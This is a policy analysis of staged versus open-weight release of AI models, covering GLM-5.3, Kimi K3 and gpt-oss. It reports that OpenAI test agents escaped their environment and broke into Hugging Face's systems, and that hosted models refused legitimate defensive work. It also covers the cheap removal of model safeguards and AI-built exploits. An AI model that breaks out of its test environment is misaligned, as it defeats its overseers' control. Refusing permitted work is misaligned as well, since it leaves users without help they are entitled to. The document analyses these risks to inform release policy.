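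A developer can combine a date with a condition by fixing the day of the decision instead of the day of publication. It might announce on 1 July that it will decide on 1 September and publish the weights on 15 September if the model passes. If the model fails or the results are incomplete, the developer would explain why and set another decision date 30 days later. After two extensions it would have to publish or cancel, and incomplete results would count as a reason to cancel. Partners would know the earliest release date and the longest wait, and software engineers and defenders would have two weeks after the decision to finish preparing.

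Z.ai could have used the same arrangement for GLM-5.3. It would have announced both the date of its decision, 28 August, and the test results that would keep the weights closed. It would then have published the actual results whatever it decided.

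## Judging what an open-weight release undoes

Z.ai still controls its hosted version of GLM-5.3, but anyone it bans can download the weights instead. After the weights are published, the only benefits of the closed period are those it has already produced.

### What ends and what survives

| What the developer had before publication | What happens to it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Power to cut off a user | Ends, because the user can run a copy or find another host |
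| Monitoring | Ends, except on the developer's own service |
| Safeguard updates for everyone | End, because each holder decides whether to install a new version |
| Hidden marks in the model's output | End in practice, because a holder can leave them out |
| Repaired software flaws | Survive wherever users have installed the repair |
| Test results | Survive, but describe only the model that testers examined |
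| Tools for detecting attacks | Survive until attackers change their methods |
| Trained defenders | Survive, and can use the published model themselves |

Tse and colleagues point out that faults in a published model also spread to everything built on it. Suppose Ines's firm and several hundred others build customer-service chatbots on the same weights, and the developer then discovers a phrase that makes the model reveal private data. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each firm has to install it, and the developer doesn't know who most of them are.

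Repaired flaws are the most durable gain from a closed period. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai reported that the 2,436 flaws in its ledger had existed for an average of 26.6 years, and that the oldest dated from 1981. A repair made during a closed period can remove a weakness that might have lasted for decades, and publishing the weights doesn't bring it back. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October. AI is partly responsible for these repairs, though nobody has worked out how many are due to closed periods.

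Staging therefore keeps its value after release only to the extent that the closed period changed the world or the model. Repairing hospitals' software changes the world, and removing a dangerous ability from the weights changes the model, but improving a classifier on the developer's own servers does neither. In the earlier worked example, a closed period that could no longer affect the decision to publish was worthwhile only if it reduced the harm of a dangerous release by more than 30 percent.

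### Hardware

The largest published models need a lot of memory. The full version of GLM-5.3 stores each weight in two bytes:

753 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,506 gigabytes

Volunteers and companies make smaller versions of open-weight models by rounding the weights so that each takes up less space. The German technology site KIberblick lists the sizes for GLM-5.3 in its article *GLM-5.3*, and the software company Unsloth lists them for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in its guide to running the model.

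| Version | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,508 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Moderately compressed | 467 GB | 861 GB |
| Most compressed | 217 GB | 594 GB |

Kimi K3 has almost four times as many weights as GLM-5.3, but Moonshot already stores most of them in about half a byte each, so there is less room to compress them further. KIberblick calculates that a Mac with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, has barely enough to load the 467 GB version of GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 needs more memory than that. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for a large service. But qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a page offering compressed copies of the model, describes running them on one machine with eight processors and 2 TB of ordinary memory.

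Compression makes a model less accurate. Unsloth measured how often each compressed version of Kimi K3 had the same most likely next token as the full model. The rate was 79 percent for the smallest version and 90 percent for the 861 GB one. A different token isn't always worse, so these figures don't show how much hacking ability the smaller versions lose. A developer could measure that loss during the closed period by compressing the model and repeating its tests on the compressed versions.

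Few people need to buy the hardware anyway. On the day Moonshot published the weights, customers could use Kimi K3 through seven providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The British and American testers who ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. Using the full allowance would cost between $300 and $1,500 at these prices.

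KIberblick argues that attackers who can afford a suitable machine could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so GLM-5.3's release helps them less than the headlines suggest. This is a fair point about cost, but a hosted provider can notice an attack and close the account, a risk that an attacker with a private copy avoids.

### Licences

Both models' licences put special conditions on companies that sell access to them.

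| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months | Hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
| What they must do before commercial use | Pass a security review by Z.ai | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |

Z.ai decides what its review covers. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a particular feature of their product, or to services that only relay requests. Ines's firm could therefore use GLM-5.3 in its billing software without asking anyone. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is under a standard MIT licence, which has no such condition.

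Moonshot's condition affects far more companies. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot could use these agreements to make hosts check their customers and share the names of those they ban, which would recover a little of the control it gave up. The clause doesn't mention safety, though, and Moonshot has an obvious commercial reason to want a share of hosts' revenue.

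Neither clause would stop a criminal with a private copy. Even explicit prohibitions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese users allegedly adapted for military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

### Removal from a hosting site

Copies of a published model spread quickly. By 2 September, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, noze had counted 94,403 downloads. The model's information page, *GLM-5.3*, has since listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Copies of Kimi K3 have spread too, including AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

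Hugging Face could find and remove all these versions, which would also stop programs from automatically fetching the model by name. Private copies would keep working.

Replacing the file is often more useful than deleting it. If the developer has fixed a fault, it can put the corrected version on the original page, and most new users will download that version without needing to know about the fault. This helps honest users, such as a hospital supplier, but won't stop a determined attacker from looking for the old version.

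### Publishing a smaller or older model

A developer can also keep its best model hosted and publish a less capable one. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered approach, in which a developer opens a model further only when there is good evidence that doing so is safe.

A smaller model is usually less capable, but more people can run it. GLM-5.3 Flash has 321 billion weights, less than half as many as the full model, and by 2 September it had almost five times as many downloads. The developer should therefore check whether many copies of the smaller model working together could do what one copy of the full model can.

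Defenders have had more time to learn what an older model can do. But other people can add to its abilities by training it further, as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

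They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, using practice challenges.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions for these tests. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

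OpenAI answered no to both. It compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below "High". On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than o3 at hacking. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the results, and the company published the weights.

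OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was much better than counting how often the model refuses, because refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. If anything, the comparison with other open models was unfair to gpt-oss, since OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training. But the test could only show what the best methods of August 2025 would achieve. People will still have the weights when better methods exist, so a developer that repeats the test should leave a generous margin below the level it considers dangerous.

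### Training without dangerous material

Since others can remove a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data, and for others they first removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats.

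A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter of two filters removed all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main collection. In the last part of training, a milder filter sent flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models couldn't compare a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

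To test whether this would last, the researchers trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000. Further training on harmless text didn't weaken the effect of the filtering, although it quickly undid an alternative safeguard added after the main training. That matters to firms like Ines's, which might otherwise remove a protection by accident while teaching a model about hospital bills.

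Still, 10,000 steps is not much for a serious attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each, that comes to

2 × 17 × $4 = $136

OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend thousands of times as much. A larger model would cost more to attack, but only one person has to pay because, as Tse and colleagues point out, whoever removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with everyone else. For the protection to hold, removing it therefore has to cost more than anyone willing to share the result would spend.

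Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. The alternative safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. An attacker who can find the right documents may need the model less, though it can still save time by reading and explaining them.

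#### Newer results

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed a subject throughout training, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The model had only about a billion weights, but an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to the model's other knowledge, though the damage became more acceptable as models grew larger.

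It isn't clear how far these results extend beyond ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls this an open question for models trained on biological sequences, which could be more directly useful than text models to someone designing a pathogen.

Removing too little training data on a subject has little effect, apparently because a model can learn much the same facts from half as many documents. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict.

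Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Most users of a general model can do without details about dangerous viruses, but programmers need a model that can identify flaws in code. Much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill also came from practice on tasks after its main training, so removing documents about hacking would not have prevented it.

A developer can still serve both groups by making two versions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the second by training the first on the missing material instead of starting from scratch. That would be fairly cheap for the developer but, according to the paper, still quite expensive for an attacker. Another method concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights,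 which the developer deletes from the public version.

With either method, the developer could publish the safer version and keep the full one in a trusted-access tier, where it can still withdraw access. But it has to plan this before training begins, because a developer that discovers dangerous knowledge during a two-week closed period has no time to filter the data and retrain a large model.

### The case for publishing

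The strongest recent example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

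A defender who needs help immediately can't wait two weeks for approval to join a trusted-access tier, and hosted models with standard safeguards may refuse the work. KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer who used a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in his own program. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. Because GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, it is useful to a defender in an emergency, but it is equally useful to the attacker.

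Open weights also limit the power of the few companies and governments that control leading models. A government order cut customers off from Fable 5 for almost 19 days, but no such order could have removed a model already on their own machines. Users who distrust the developer see it as an advantage that the model can't be withdrawn. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims, researchers can study how a model works internally, and communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. These benefits are real, although Z.ai, which helped write their framework, has an interest in the argument.

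### The case against publishing

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's argument overstated. He argues that developers shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang similarly argues that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. Zhang also cites early surveys suggesting that experts increasingly expect AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term.

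Hosted models are not safe either. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that work on almost any request. But xAI and Google can repair their models for everyone, which Z.ai can no longer do for GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face's experience shows that an open model can help a skilled company during an attack, but not that a small hospital could have used one as well, or that defenders as a whole gain more than attackers. Volunteer maintainers already receive reports of several times as many flaws as they can fix, so a model that finds still more could easily help attackers more than defenders at first.

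The case for publishing a model's weights is strongest where the benefit doesn't depend on the dangerous ability. A filtered or somewhat older model is good enough for most work on neglected languages, private records and the inner workings of AI. Defenders are the hardest to serve this way because they may need the same abilities as attackers.

### Evidence of misuse

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs that direct AI agents through the steps of an attack. Security professionals had developed many of these programs to test their own defences. One program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on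 the European Commission in October.

The agency said these attacks had become cheaper because such programs were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The warning is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it doesn't show how many attacks used them and how many used hosted models whose protections had failed.

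It also doesn't prove that publishing weights caused the rise. The timing suggests a link, since Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all released large models in July and August, shortly before the rise began. But the attack programs were spreading at the same time, and some of the attackers would probably have used hosted models without open ones. The NCSC did not specifically blame GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

The agency also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. If that is typical, using a closed period to find obscure flaws would have done little to stop them. Helping organisations install old updates and replace exposed passwords might have done more.

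The warning is not reassuring, though, because the attacks the NCSC described were easy to detect, and it may have missed stealthier ones. Investigators could help by recording which model an attacker used and whether it was a private copy, a hosted open-weight model or resold access to a closed one.

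## Judging whether a competitor's comparable model makes staging pointless

Restricting a model prevents an attack only if the attacker can't carry it out as well with something else. Suppose Ines's developer keeps its weights private because the model can write working attack programs, and in the same month a rival publishes a model that writes them equally well. An attacker the developer turned away downloads the rival's model. The hospitals are no safer than if the developer had published its own weights, and Ines, who follows the rules, is still waiting for approval. If she gives up and uses the rival's model too, the developer also doesn't learn what people do with such tools.

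The students who copied GPT-2 made this argument in 2019, and it has become stronger as more companies publish large models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe takes it further. Saxe worries less about a brilliant agent with restricted access than about a fairly good one that criminal groups can run privately at every stage of an attack, since no single task holds most of these groups back. Z.ai used a related argument to promote GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it presented the launch as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers need advanced tools too.

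How far a competitor's model weakens the case for staging depends on whether it can actually do the same task, when it arrives, and what defenders have done by then.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI faced this problem in 2022 with DALL-E 2, a hosted model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company announced it on 6 April and gave a few hundred people access, then added more from a waiting list. It had removed many violent and sexual pictures from the training data, and its filters rejected requests for such pictures. As the filters improved, OpenAI loosened other rules, and in September it let users upload and edit pictures of real faces.

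On 22 August, 138 days after the announcement, Stability AI published the weights of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its safety filter was a separate piece of code that anyone could remove, and people soon used the model to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, citing improved safeguards. Competition may well have been another reason, though outsiders can't tell how much it mattered.

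OpenAI's caution kept such images off its own service but did little for the people shown in them. The company had spent the months of staged access working on DALL-E 2's filters, which could not stop people from making the images with a rival model that had no filters. It had not set out to help websites detect fake images or to help victims get them removed.

Stable Diffusion didn't have to match DALL-E 2 at everything to substitute for it. For somebody making a fake nude of a classmate, the missing filter mattered more than the quality of the picture.

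### Comparable at which task

A comparable model is another developer's model that can do the same dangerous task about as well. Two models can be level at one task and far apart at another, so a developer should compare them on the tasks that led it to restrict access. In hacking, an attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means writing a program that uses the flaw to attack. Z.ai published these scores when it launched GLM-5.3:

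| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find a flaw in source code and confirm it | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Turn flaws into attacks (869 tasks) | 105 solved | 181 solved | 216 solved |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same tasks | 130 solved | 247 solved | 293 solved |

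GLM-5.3's lead at finding flaws is about 11 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was close behind at 83.3 percent, so by August several developers had models that were roughly equal at finding flaws. The gap at exploiting flaws is much too large to dismiss as chance.

KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* attributes the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's information page, *GLM-5.3*, labels the whole column containing them "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If Fable 5's classifiers passed some of the test requests to Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 is better than those scores suggest.

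Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that Anthropic found a much smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on V8 flaws, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks using other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 percent and Mythos Preview at 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. One researcher also left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

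By September, then, Anthropic could deny attackers very little by restricting Mythos Preview, but it could still deny them the additional skill of Mythos 5.

A rival's model is also a poor substitute if attackers can't get at it. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, but the model gives criminals few new options as long as OpenAI checks who uses it. GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted access,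 so it has an interest in these findings, though the exploit scores also make its own lead look small.

A harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work, can make up for some of the model's weakness. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its agents beat Mythos in several tests, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* argues that open-weight models and their harnesses are getting close to matching closed models. A developer judging whether a rival's model is comparable should therefore test the best combination of model and harness an attacker could assemble.

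### The measured lag

The lag is the time from when a capability first appears in a closed model to when it appears in an open-weight one. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag in general ability was four months. They measured ability with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

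"Not clearly better" is a generous standard, because Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations from random samples of the benchmark results. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones for technically minded beginners to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one from five months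 earlier. On the simulated company network that Kimi K3 also attacked, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

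In October, after GLM-5.3 came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the model matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This estimate uses a hacking version of Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* An index made up mostly of tests for finding flaws would probably give a shorter lag.

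CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a study summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* give similar figures. The study ranked hacking tasks by how long they take human experts.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
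| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Study reported by 4o4 AI | Hacking | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI and Epoch AI results agree fairly well that open models lag a leading closed developer's by about half a year, give or take two months. The October figure doesn't prove that the lag is growing again, because the two organizations used different tests and different open models.

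Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. Epoch AI warns that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent on a public set of programming problems, while on a programming test that CAISI keeps private they scored 42 and 61 percent.

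A lag measured in months also leaves out price. AISI calculated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help a lot with a step the model completes one time in 50, but not with one it can never complete.

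#### Models nobody has released

All these measurements use models that testers can access, and leading developers don't release everything they have. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it to customers in May, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is three months, although the open model's developer was seven months behind. Epoch AI therefore expects its figure to understate the gap.

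For defenders, however, the measured figure may be the right one, because they can't use a model that is still inside the company. In this example, they get only three months to prepare. If the company had given a small group of them access in January, that group would have had all seven months.

Open developers have unreleased models too. In mid-August Z.ai had finished GLM-5.3 but was holding back the weights, so a comparison limited to published weights would have missed it. A developer that relies on last month's lag could find that its rival already has a comparable model ready to release.

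### How the forecasts turned out

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

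Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Stamos spoke and less than three months after Anthropic's forecast. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. The first such open model therefore came at least three months before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast.

The forecast was about "many" companies, though, and that part may still prove roughly right. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said in June it had built its own version of Mythos. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected his company to have an open model rivaling Fable by the end of the year.

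The closed developers have since released more capable models. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in May, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Each such model starts another lag, during which its developer can again offer defenders something that attackers don't have.

### Several competitors shorten the wait

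A developer may think each of its rivals unlikely to publish a comparable model soon and still face one almost at once. Suppose there are five rivals, and each has an 8 percent chance of publishing in any given month. A single rival would have a 39 percent chance of doing so within six months. The chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 0.92

because all five have to hold back for six months, which makes 30 separate chances to publish. The average wait falls from 12.5 months with one rival to about three with five.

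This calculation wrongly treats the rivals as independent. They buy similar chips, read the same papers and may all be waiting to distil the same closed model. A 30 percent chance that some shared obstacle stopped all five for six months would lower the chance of a release to about 64 percent. But one company's release may also prompt the others to hurry.

### Adding a competitor to the worked example

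In the earlier example, waiting beat immediate release by 18 units, but only because no competitor had a comparable model. Let q be the chance that a competitor publishes one anyway, and a the share of harm that defenders prevent because they had time to prepare. The example still assumes that the closed period reveals every danger.

If the model proves safe, the developer publishes it and the competitor makes no difference. If it proves dangerous, the developer withholds it. With probability 1 − q nobody else publishes one, so withholding avoids the harm H and gives up the benefit B. With probability q the competitor's model brings both the benefit and the harm, and all that waiting has achieved is to reduce the harm by aH. Therefore

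gain from waiting = p[(1 − q)(H − B) + qaH] − c − ph

With the same numbers as before, this is 30(1 − q) + 40qa − 12.

| Chance of a competing release (q) | No harm prevented (a = 0) | 20% prevented | 40% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.92 | −9.6 | −2.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | −12 | −4 | 4 |

If preparation achieves nothing, the gain from waiting disappears at q = 0.6, and a developer facing the five rivals above should publish at once. The objection is correct on those assumptions. But even when a competing release is certain, waiting is worthwhile if preparation prevents more than 30 percent of the harm. The same threshold applied earlier to a developer that would publish regardless of what it found, because the dangerous model is released in both cases.

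The formula can also account for how soon a competitor releases its model. Suppose a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over two years, after which defences catch up. If the competitor releases after six months, three-quarters of that period remains, so q is 0.75. Waiting is then worthwhile if preparation prevents more than 15 percent of the remaining harm. With a lag of two months, the threshold would be about 25 percent.

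The loss from waiting, c, may change as well. Once customers can use a rival's model, society loses less while the developer waits, but the developer may lose more. A company that feels this pressure has a reason to overestimate q.

### How much harm preparation can prevent

A developer that withholds its model from everyone outside gives defenders nothing, so *a* is zero. Under strong competition, the value of a closed period comes mainly from the people the developer gives access to.

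Even then, preparation has to succeed at several steps. Suppose 60 percent of the expected harm would come through software flaws that somebody could repair. If defenders repair half of these before the competitor's release, and 80 percent of users install the repairs, then

a = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

which is below the 30 percent needed when a competing release is certain. Repairing two-thirds of the flaws instead of half would raise a to 0.32.

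The evidence so far suggests that a is often low. Aspen Digital finds that Mythos and similar models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair, which is consistent with the growing backlog among volunteer maintainers.

A repair can also help an attacker if it becomes public before users have it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox's 200 million users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. If a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read the victim's files. Defenders who count a flaw as repaired when the fix appears online will therefore overestimate a. They should count it once users have installed the fix, and software makers should deliver fixes as soon as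 possible after publishing them.

Harm may also arrive slowly for reasons unrelated to preparation. Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* reports that more than a month after Z.ai published the model, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to it. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators often can't tell which model wrote a program. In June, a security researcher told Axios that criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but mostly lacked the skill. If that was the main obstacle, defenders may have more time than the lag suggests.

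### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as search engines already allow. The paper proposes six steps: identifying the threat, estimating how large it was without open models, listing existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how hard that risk would be to defend against, and stating the assumptions. Most of the earlier misuse studies it reviewed had skipped some of these steps. It did find considerable marginal risk from open image models used to make sexual pictures of others without consent.

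A developer shouldn't count all the harm its model could do as harm its release would cause, because some of that harm may already be possible with other available models. The harm a release would add is its marginal risk, which OpenAI considered in its biology tests of gpt-oss. If a competitor's comparable model means that a release adds no marginal risk, there is no safety reason to stage it.

The difficulty is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose five companies publish in turn, and each model makes attackers 10 percent more effective than the last. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they make attackers 61 percent more effective:

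1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year. If the total increase in risk since then is large, the small amount added by one more model is a poor excuse for releasing it. Governments and defenders can also use this comparison to see how much the danger has grown, though it doesn't show that withholding the model would help, because the other models would still be available.

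Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, assumes that capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she points out that only a few companies can afford a new capability at first, but it then becomes cheaper until many people can have it. She calls this period an adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to build defences instead of trying to prevent the spread permanently. AISI's idea of preparation time is much the same.

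I find no conflict between this view and Kapoor and colleagues' framework, which already asks how well people can defend themselves. 

A buffer is hard to rely on because nobody knows its length in advance, and some defences take longer to put in place than any lag yet measured. A hospital can install an update in six months but may need years to replace a scanner whose maker no longer writes updates.

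### Safety policies that follow a competitor

Some developers allow for this objection in their own rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

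The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, had a similar clause. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

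Such clauses are reasonable in principle, because a safeguard that no longer prevents anything still wastes honest users' time. But the developer decides whether a rival's model is comparable, and it also gains customers by relaxing its rules. And if every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

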